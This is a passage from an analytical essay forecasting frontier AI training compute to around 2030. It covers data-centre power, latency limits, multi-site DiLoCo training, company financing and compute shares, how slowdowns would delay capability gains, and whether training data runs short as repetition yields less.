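This is about 11 times Grok 4's estimated training compute but only 1/37 of 2e29. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double it to 1.1e28, and also training for 8.6 months would raise it to 2.4e28. The developer would still need about eight times as many chips to reach 2e29. Even Hyperion, used in the same way, would fall short by a factor of 3.4. These figures assume that one run uses the whole site, but Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor.

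If the seven-month doubling continues, the largest site will have about 5.2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Hyperion's planned 3.7 million is only three or four months behind that trend. Since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, most sites that could exceed Hyperion by then should already be under construction.

If the same trend continued, one site would have 56 million H100-equivalents by January 2030, enough for 2e29 FLOP in 120 days even in 16-bit arithmetic. The 2024 study expected 2030 chips to use about 425 watts per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, the site would need 24 GW, and Epoch AI thought even 10 GW in one place was unlikely. Unless chip efficiency improves much faster than expected, growth at single sites has to slow before 2030.

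A 5 GW campus with 2030 chips would hold about 12 million H100-equivalents and could supply 8.5e28 FLOP of 8-bit arithmetic in 120 days. A developer that wants 2e29 FLOP in the same time will probably have to link several sites.

### The latency wall

At some point, adding chips stops making training faster, because some steps have to happen in order. Each batch of tokens uses the parameters updated after the previous batch, and within a batch, each layer uses the previous layer's output. More chips can process a larger batch, but beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, adding tokens to a batch improves the model very little.

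Epoch AI estimated the shortest possible time for each step. A Transformer layer performs four matrix multiplications in a row, and training runs through the layer twice, once forward and once backward. Within a server of eight chips, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including 9.2 to share the results among the chips. A layer therefore needs at least 110 microseconds per batch, however many servers the developer has.

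The study combined this with batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured maximum for GPT-4, and a nine-month run. With a minimum of 120 microseconds per layer, the largest compute-optimal model would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6e31 FLOP to train. Larger models have to spread each multiplication over several servers, which raises the minimum to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP. If the critical batch size also grows with the model, the limit is 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, at least 15 times the compute of the projected run.

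Efficiency may drop long before that. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* concludes that, with the technology of the time, developers could not efficiently complete a run larger than 2e28 FLOP in three months, because chips would spend most of their time waiting for data.

Newer hardware and larger batches should raise this threshold. Nvidia's GB200 system links 72 chips in one rack, compared with the eight per server in the 2024 calculation, so fewer results have to travel over the slower network between servers. The critical batch size may also be much larger than the 60 million tokens in that calculation. Extrapolating from work by Bergsma and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion. But that is far larger than any batch size developers have disclosed, such as DeepSeek-V3's maximum of 63 million. A run of 2e29 could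 therefore have much lower utilisation than the 35 to 40 per cent assumed here, and would then need more chips or more time.

### Training one model across several sites

The simplest way to use several sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model, processes part of every batch and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change that parameter. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients, each as large as the model, and make the same update before starting the next batch. They don't need to exchange the training text or the intermediate results of each layer.

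Epoch AI designed a network to test whether a 10 GW training run could be spread across many sites. It would connect 23 sites near existing gas plants with 4,800 km of optical fibre. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and train on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 1.1 billion tokens per batch, training would take 1.8 million updates, so each update would have to finish in about 4.8 seconds for the run to take 100 days.

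Light crosses the network in 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradients takes about 0.2 seconds over links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, training would take less than 5 per cent longer. The network would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of constructing the data centres. However, the design assumes that engineers have already solved how to coordinate the chips within each site.

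This approach has precedents. Google linked nearby buildings to train Gemini 2.5, while in 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. Both involved far fewer than 23 sites, but they used ordinary data parallelism, which keeps every copy of the model identical.

Low-communication methods let the copies drift apart for a while. In DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, each site trains alone for H steps, where H can be several hundred. The sites then share how far their parameters have moved:

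Δ = average over all sites of (parameters at the last exchange − parameters now)

An outer optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, with momentum carrying part of earlier updates into the next one. Averaging the sites' parameters instead gives a noticeably worse model. Because the sites exchange data once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that eight workers matched fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

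Those exchanges still come in bursts, so the links have to be fast enough to handle them. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. With 4-bit gradients, it needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

Both versions still require every site to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. A site that fails can rejoin later without stopping the others.

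Chip failures become a serious problem at this scale. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year on average, one fails every 26 seconds. In a simulation, a conventional system spent 27 per cent of its time on useful training, or 58 per cent if it could drop failed chips and continue. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups spent 88 per cent.

In the training experiments, a 5-billion-parameter model scored about the same with either method, even with simulated failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

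Despite these results, the method may still waste some compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one DiLoCo worker to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, cutting compute by a third raises the model's loss by only about 2 per cent, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in benchmark averages for small models. If the same pattern continued, a run with 10,000 workers would need six times the compute of a single-worker run to reach the same quality. A company with a few large sites and its own fibre would lose less compute by synchronising after every batch.

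Low-communication methods also remain publicly unproven at frontier scale. The largest pretraining runs distributed over the internet used 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than Grok 4. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with DiLoCo. Its sites trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes synchronising. Google's experiment with a 5-billion-parameter model used about 3e22 FLOP.

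Training runs over the internet have grown about 20x a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to catch up with large developers this decade. Large developers already have the chips, and Epoch AI expects them to build the biggest single sites they can power and to link sites mainly for clusters larger than 10 GW. If so, distance between sites is unlikely to prevent a 2e29 run.

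### A year-by-year projection from hardware

In 2026, an independent analyst projected pretraining compute from the power a leading AI company might have and the chips it could install. The analyst also estimated how large a model that company could serve to users.

| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Pretraining FLOP | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 | 10 trillion |
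| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1e29 | 790 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 | 1,400 trillion |

These estimates assume that every training run lasts three months and uses 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. For 2028, 3 GW would power about 2.5 million Nvidia Blackwell processors (a GB200 chip contains two). At 2.5e15 FLOP per second each, they would supply about 2e28 FLOP over the run.

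The model sizes depend on memory per rack. To generate a token, the hardware has to read the model's active parameters from memory, and for a large model serving many users at once, this means reading nearly all the parameters. A model too big for one rack can be split over several, but each token then has to pass through them in turn. The analyst requires 80 tokens per second and assumes that the system produces three tokens per pass, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds for a pass. If a rack takes t milliseconds to read its full memory and parameters fill half of it, the number of racks N must satisfy:

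(N + 1) × t / 2 ≤ 37.5

A GB200 rack holds 14 terabytes and takes 24 milliseconds to read, so a model can use two racks. Half their combined memory holds about 27 trillion parameters at 4 bits each. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra racks would hold 110 terabytes and take about 13 milliseconds to read, so a model could use four racks and have up to 442 trillion parameters. The model projected for 2028 is much smaller because there isn't enough compute to train a larger one. Training compute remains a tighter limit than rack memory after that, even though the projection makes later models larger to compensate for a shortage of data.

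This is one person's guess, and its figures for later years depend on chips that Nvidia has not yet shipped. The analyst inferred the power figures from company contracts, interviews and an outside forecast of global AI capacity. The 2028 estimate is at least plausible given current construction, since Hyperion alone could supply 2.7e28 FLOP in 120 days in 8-bit arithmetic. A company could also plausibly obtain 7 GW of power by 2030, especially across several sites.

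The projection of 1e29 FLOP for 2030 is half of Epoch AI's 2e29, largely because the analyst assumes a smaller share of a company's compute goes to one training run. The analyst gives pretraining a quarter of the 28 GW that the company has by then. Epoch AI allows up to 80 per cent for one run, which would yield about 3e29 FLOP in three months on the same hardware.

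## Money, construction time and the share of compute given to one run

The power, chips and networks forecast to be available by 2030 would be enough for a training run of about 2e29 FLOP. A company will attempt such a run only if it can raise the money, finish the data centres in time and spare the chips from its other work.

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A 2e29 FLOP run needs about 6 GW for seven months or 12 GW for 100 days, so the developer would need data centres worth $230 billion to $460 billion. With that cost spread over five years, the run's share is roughly $25 billion in either case, before interest and running costs. Other work has to cover the rest, so the decision to build depends on what the company expects to earn from all its models.

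### Longer waits between decision and deployment

In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow even without physical limits. They reasoned that a thousandfold increase in compute would cost roughly a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Investors will therefore prefer to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait for the resulting models to be released and earn revenue before paying for the next one.

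Each of these steps also takes longer than the last. To estimate the lead time from planning a project to deploying the model, Edelman and Ho ask what a company must buy or build at each level of investment.

| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
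| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but Meta waited six months for 10,000. Machines for upgrading a chip factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the owner then has to install them and reduce the number of faulty chips. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for permits. As spending rises from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time grows by four to five years, or about a year for each tenfold increase.

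OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and Edelman and Ho put its growth at 2.2x a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but they expect longer lead times to delay it to around 2035. Their best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year, though they mention eight months elsewhere and call four months plausible. The delay depends heavily on how these waits add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. Edelman and Ho get about five because they let the delays accumulate as compute grows.

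Edelman and Ho raise other doubts about their own argument. Investors might not have to wait for revenue if better benchmarks could predict a model's economic value. Construction can also go much faster than usual, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, a government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up building. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but in a company's total compute first. They thought training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if companies gave them a larger share of that compute.

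### Spending has sped up so far

Edelman and Ho took their 2.2x growth rate from OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Growth has since been faster. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put growth in compute spending at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI's stock of compute grew 3x a year from mid-2025 instead of 2.2x, it would reach a trillion dollars in 2029, ignoring lead times.

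Investors also have less reason to doubt the returns than they did in 2025. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, but cautions that coding agents may have caused a temporary spurt. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, when its quarterly revenue rose to $17 billion and it returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

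Lenders have paid for much of the expansion before the revenue arrived. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provide $34.5 billion of this to a separate company, which buys more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the debt from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the loans. The other $4.5 billion lacks this protection and pays 8.5 per cent interest, against 5.75 per cent on the largest protected portion, partly because its lenders are also last in line for repayment.

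The remaining $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. Google covers some of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents the sites and supplies them to Anthropic, stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, which seems right for companies whose suppliers are willing to share the risk. But about 91 per cent of the debt has some backing from Broadcom or Google, so investors may have been judging those two companies as much as Anthropic.

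Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future compute purchases and leases, with half of it due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That half is about the price of 12 GW of data centres, although it also has to pay for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that five of the largest deals will together cost an average of $103 billion a year, about 1.5 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their chips, but it can cancel a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027.

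Cloud companies have less room to fund further spending increases from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that five of the largest were on course to spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. The Information called capital the main bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from three firms that rent out AI chips. Those three firms have weaker credit than Google or Broadcom, so the claim doesn't necessarily contradict the Anthropic case.

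Construction delays affect even a company with plenty of money. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded the capacity it had bought for the third quarter of 2026, it secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments. It said their high price caused most of its swing to an operating loss. Short-term rental gives one company more chips quickly but leaves fewer for others.

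The leading companies could outgrow the industry because they started with a small share. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they start at 20 per cent and their compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, as new capacity has since 2024, they would need all of the world's AI compute after about three and a half years.

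Well before then, their growth would have to slow or the whole industry would have to build faster. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4x growth would require world spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of today's world output. This spending requirement is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown late in the decade than the lead-time estimates, because it holds even if companies learn to build much faster.

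### From a company's chips to its largest run

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are the central estimates in Epoch AI's data on chip users. The OpenAI estimate is among the better supported because the company disclosed its power capacity, which rose from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW in two years. The DeepMind figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

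Companies divide these chips between inference and research and development (R&D). R&D includes experiments, generating training data, training models they never release, and the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the three companies with usable figures.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
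|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of training models released about three months later, which they estimated from the models' training compute using assumed ranges for utilisation and chip prices. A family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's estimated training cost. Excluding the cost of training them lowers training's share of MiniMax's R&D spending to 12.2 per cent, which is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes experiments for the video models.

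Companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to establish whether it holds. The table measures spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending because chips often sit idle during experiments.

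A small share of a year's budget can still mean a large share of the chips while the run lasts. With 9.6 per cent of its annual R&D compute, a company could use all its R&D chips for 35 days, or 35 per cent of them for 100 days. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so 35 per cent of its R&D chips would be about 17.5 per cent of the total. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 100 days would give:

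1.74 million × 17.5% × 1e15 FLOP per second × 40% × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.05e27 FLOP

That is about twice Grok 4's estimated training compute. The calculation applies a share from 2024 to the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and assumes that all the final training goes into one run, so it illustrates the scale but does not estimate the compute of any actual model.

### How long a rising share can hide a slowdown

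Suppose this company's total compute grows 2.5x a year, and in 2026 the company doubles the share of that compute it gives to its largest run. Compute for the largest run then grows 5x that year, which matches the old trend even though total compute grew only 2.5x.

| End of year | Whole company for 100 days (FLOP) | Share for one run | Largest run (FLOP) | 5x trend (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
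| 2025 | 6.0e27 | 17.5% | 1.05e27 | 1.05e27 |
| 2026 | 1.5e28 | 35% | 5.3e27 | 5.3e27 |
| 2027 | 3.8e28 | 35% | 1.3e28 | 2.6e28 |
| 2028 | 9.4e28 | 35% | 3.3e28 | 1.3e29 |
| 2029 | 2.4e29 | 35% | 8.2e28 | 6.6e29 |

By the end of 2029, the run is an eighth of the size the trend implies. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double it to 1.6e29 FLOP, close to the 2e29 that the physical limits allow. The company would have 68 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 29 GW at the chip efficiency Epoch AI expected for 2030. That is almost exactly the power the independent analyst projects for a leading company that year. A company whose compute kept growing about 4x a year to 2029, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, would need roughly 190 GW.

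A developer that wants to stay on the 5x trend has to raise the share every year. The time before it reaches the highest share it can afford is:

years = ln(highest share / starting share) / ln(5 / yearly growth in total compute)

Starting from 17.5 per cent, this gives:

| Growth in total compute | Until one run takes 40% | Until one run takes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
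| 3x a year | 1.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 4x a year | 3.7 years | 6.8 years |

The 2.5x row agrees well with Edelman and Ho's estimate of one to two years. A share of 40 per cent is already high. If a company divides its compute as OpenAI did in 2025, that share would take four-fifths of its R&D chips, and a share of 80 per cent would force it to take chips away from paying customers. Even a smaller increase leaves fewer chips for experiments, which may slow the company's search for better algorithms.

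### Competition from customers

Demand for inference could push the training share down instead. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could generate was growing 3.4x a year, while demand was growing about 10x. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as the tokens Google processes, and a token from a small model takes much less compute to generate than one from a large model. Supply may also be growing faster than estimated. By November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for serving AI agents had risen 4.6x in a year, although compute had risen only 2.6x.

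Company accounts show that R&D's share of compute fell at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 but rose at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's filing that training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, up from at least 51 per cent a year earlier. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent. The R&D figure includes some inference, because it counts Anthropic's own staff using Claude.

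Anthropic made this choice while it had more demand than it could serve. It earned nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent serving customers, so moving chips from research to customers would probably have raised its income immediately. The company evidently expected better models to be worth more than the lost sales. A company under pressure to show a profit might choose differently.

Most projections give training a minority of compute late in the decade. Kumar and Manning assume 30 per cent, and the independent analyst assumes a quarter for pretraining alone. Epoch AI's 2024 study is the exception, at up to 80 per cent for one run. These figures are assumptions, and they are shares of different totals, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that training will get a minority. The difference in shares matters less than the growth rate. If R&D's share of the example company's compute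 fell from half to 30 per cent by 2029, the largest run would use 4.9e28 FLOP instead of 8.2e28.

### What slower growth would do to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay AI progress. It measures an AI system's ability by its time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. The research organisation METR found that the time horizon for 50 per cent success on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

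In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and the quality of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, A settles into growth at λ/β times the rate of E. Suppose training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute. Then:

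growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 per cent more training compute. Because horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon, so the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

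The paper tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose models differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91 per cent of the variation in log time horizon that remained after allowing for each family and benchmark. Adjusting for how far each model was from compute-optimal training raised this to 95 per cent. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the paper doesn't treat two families as decisive evidence.

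One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it has to happen after compute growth slows.

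These dates depend on the assumption that compute, not researchers' time, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. If AI can do much of the research, the delays could be far shorter. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, though this doesn't show how much the agents speed up research.

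The model's assumption of a constant link between compute and ability is also questionable. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds a rise of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A new training method can apparently change how much ability a company gets from its compute. The model is therefore more useful for showing the effect of a slowdown, all else equal, than for predicting when AI will reach particular milestones in the 2030s.

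### Pauses and calls for restraint

Developers may also slow down deliberately. There were both training pauses and calls to pace AI development in 2026, but the effect on training compute in 2030 depends on how long a pause lasts and whether construction continues. If training compute would otherwise grow 4x a year, delaying the whole schedule by two weeks makes the largest run at any given date about 5 per cent smaller. A six-month delay halves it, and a one-year delay cuts it to a quarter.

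If the company keeps adding chips during the pause, it can make up most of the loss with a larger run afterwards. Spending so far shows little sign of a lasting slowdown. In its November filing, Anthropic expected to use more short-term compute in the near term, and it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it trains nothing. Restraint would substantially lower the 2030 forecast only if it stopped new data centres, capped the size of training runs or lasted for many months.

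## Whether there will be enough training data

A 2e29 FLOP run needs hundreds or thousands of trillions of tokens if most of the compute goes to pretraining. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion, one of the largest totals any developer has disclosed.

### How many tokens a run needs

In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, C. For a model trained on r tokens per active parameter:

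tokens = √(r × C / 6)

For C = 2e29 FLOP:

| Tokens per active parameter | Basis | Tokens needed | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 820 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 40 | Meta's fit for Llama 3 | 1,150 trillion | 29 trillion |
| 120 | Sparsity of 8 | 2,000 trillion | 17 trillion |
| 240 | Sparsity of about 30 | 2,800 trillion | 12 trillion |

The ratio of 240 comes from *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an earlier essay by the independent analyst who made the year-by-year hardware projection. The essay multiplies Llama's ratio of 40 by six because experiments published in January 2025 found that a model with a sparsity of 32 should train on about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one. For a sparsity of 8, the multiplier was about three.

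These ratios are rough, because the two factors come from different datasets and 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times Llama's compute. One reader of the analyst's later projection pointed to a newer scaling law in which the best ratio keeps rising with compute, which would further increase the demand for data. But a developer short of data can choose a less sparse model. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of the ratio, so the twelvefold range of ratios in the table changes it by a factor of only 3.5.

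### What the supply estimates include

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) gives the standard estimate of the text supply. The calculation starts with about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, at 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

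Filtering then leaves only 10 to 40 per cent of the text, but training on what remains several times can be as useful as having up to five times as much of it, so the two adjustments nearly cancel out. This leaves an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, enough for a run of 5e28 FLOP at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest datasets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or about a year earlier if developers train on more data than is compute-optimal.

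The forecast was that datasets would grow 2.4x a year. The increase from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to Qwen3's 36 trillion in 2025 matches that rate. If growth continued at that rate, the largest dataset would reach 400 trillion tokens around the start of 2028. The comparison is only a rough check on the forecast, because the leading closed developers don't publish their dataset sizes.

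In its 2024 study, Epoch AI also counted images, video and audio. It estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add roughly 400 trillion tokens, about as much as the text. Audio would add 50 trillion to 100 trillion. After simulating the uncertainties in quality, repetition and growth to 2030, Epoch AI estimated that there would be 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens.

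Reaching the top of that range would require, for example, 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, with the total doubling by 2030, 80 per cent discarded as low quality and the rest used for training ten times. This gives about 24 quadrillion tokens, but it assumes that the tenth pass over the data is as useful as the first and that a token of video is as useful as a token of text. Epoch AI acknowledged that there was little research on how much training on other media improves language ability.

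The study converted its range into training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. At 240 tokens per parameter, the same data would support only a twelfth as much compute, or about 5e27 to 1e31 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP falls inside both ranges, so the supply could be ample or badly short.

### The projected shortfall

The independent analyst assumes a supply of 200 trillion unique tokens, near the low end, with perhaps half of them text. Demand passes that level in 2027.

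| Year of model | Tokens wanted | Shortfall | Passes over the data | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 350 trillion | 1.75x | 1.3 | 3.8 trillion |
| 2028 | 900 trillion | 4.5x | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion |
| 2030 | 2,000 trillion | 10x | 3.1 | 26 trillion |
| 2031 | 3,000 trillion | 15x | 3.9 | 48 trillion |

The last two columns assume that the developer repeats the data and enlarges the model by the same factor, the square root of the shortfall. For 2028, √4.5 is about 2.1, so training makes 2.1 passes over the data, and the model has 2.1 times as many active parameters as it would with unlimited data. Total compute stays the same. The analyst guesses that, because of the shortage, the 2028 model would have about 20 times the effective compute of the 2026 model instead of 30 times.

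Readers of *Slowdown After 2028* doubted that repeating data would work so well with very large datasets. A corpus of tens of trillions of tokens already contains many explanations of the same ideas in different words, so a second pass might add less than it does in small experiments. The analyst replied that scaling laws already reflect this redundancy, because researchers measure them on real text. Another reader added that some facts appear only once in a trillion tokens, and more data still helps with those.

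The objection about quality is harder to answer. Scaling laws assume that extra tokens resemble the earlier ones, but developers presumably use their best text first, so good data could become scarce before data as a whole does. Repeating good text instead of adding bad text helps. In an experiment cited in the discussion, training twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia beat training once on the whole dataset. The supply could also be larger than the analyst assumes, because outsiders don't know how much code, video and user data the leading companies have collected.

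### How far repetition goes

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what repeated data is worth. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes, or epochs, over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. They summarised their results with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh data that would be equally useful:

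effective data = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−k/15)))

Training for four epochs on the same data is worth as much as training for one epoch on 3.7 times as much unique data. The gains fade quickly after about 16 epochs, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the unique data.

This formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition because it never lets loss rise. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, represent this with an extra term in the usual scaling law:

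L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × k × N/U

The first three terms are those of Hoffmann and colleagues, except that D now includes repeated tokens. P is a fitted constant. The penalty is larger for big models and small datasets, so the best use of extra compute is often a larger model with fewer epochs. In a test with 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the optimum under the older Chinchilla law was 700 million parameters and ten epochs. Under a more detailed version of the new law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, which reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.4 to 17.7.

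That result matches the analyst's rule almost exactly, because √10 is about 3.2 and the recommended model is 3.1 times larger. In each of the other two tests, the new law gave five epochs, while the rule would give 3.5 and 2.8.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) provides the most direct measurements, comparing each run on repeated data with runs on fresh data. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for those trained on 300. The number of epochs this took barely changed with model size, which is some evidence against the concern that repetition works only in small experiments, but the largest model compared had just 361 million parameters.

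Chai and Xiong also predict that, with a fixed dataset, extra compute eventually stops helping however a developer divides it between parameters and epochs. From their fit, they estimate that a model trained on 500 million unique tokens reaches that point at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or about 2.6e18 FLOP. But Lovelace and colleagues, using a much larger model and the same number of unique tokens, were still reducing loss at nearly eight times that compute. The stopping point evidently depends on the training method and the range of models tested, so it would be unwise to extrapolate the estimate to 200 trillion tokens.

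These experiments used dense models, so they don't show whether the penalty for a sparse model depends on its active or total parameters. Under Chai and Xiong's formula, using total rather than active parameters makes the penalty for the analyst's 2031 model almost 40 times larger. If the penalty does depend on total parameters, developers short of data would have to give up much of the benefit of sparsity.

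### Using extra compute to save data

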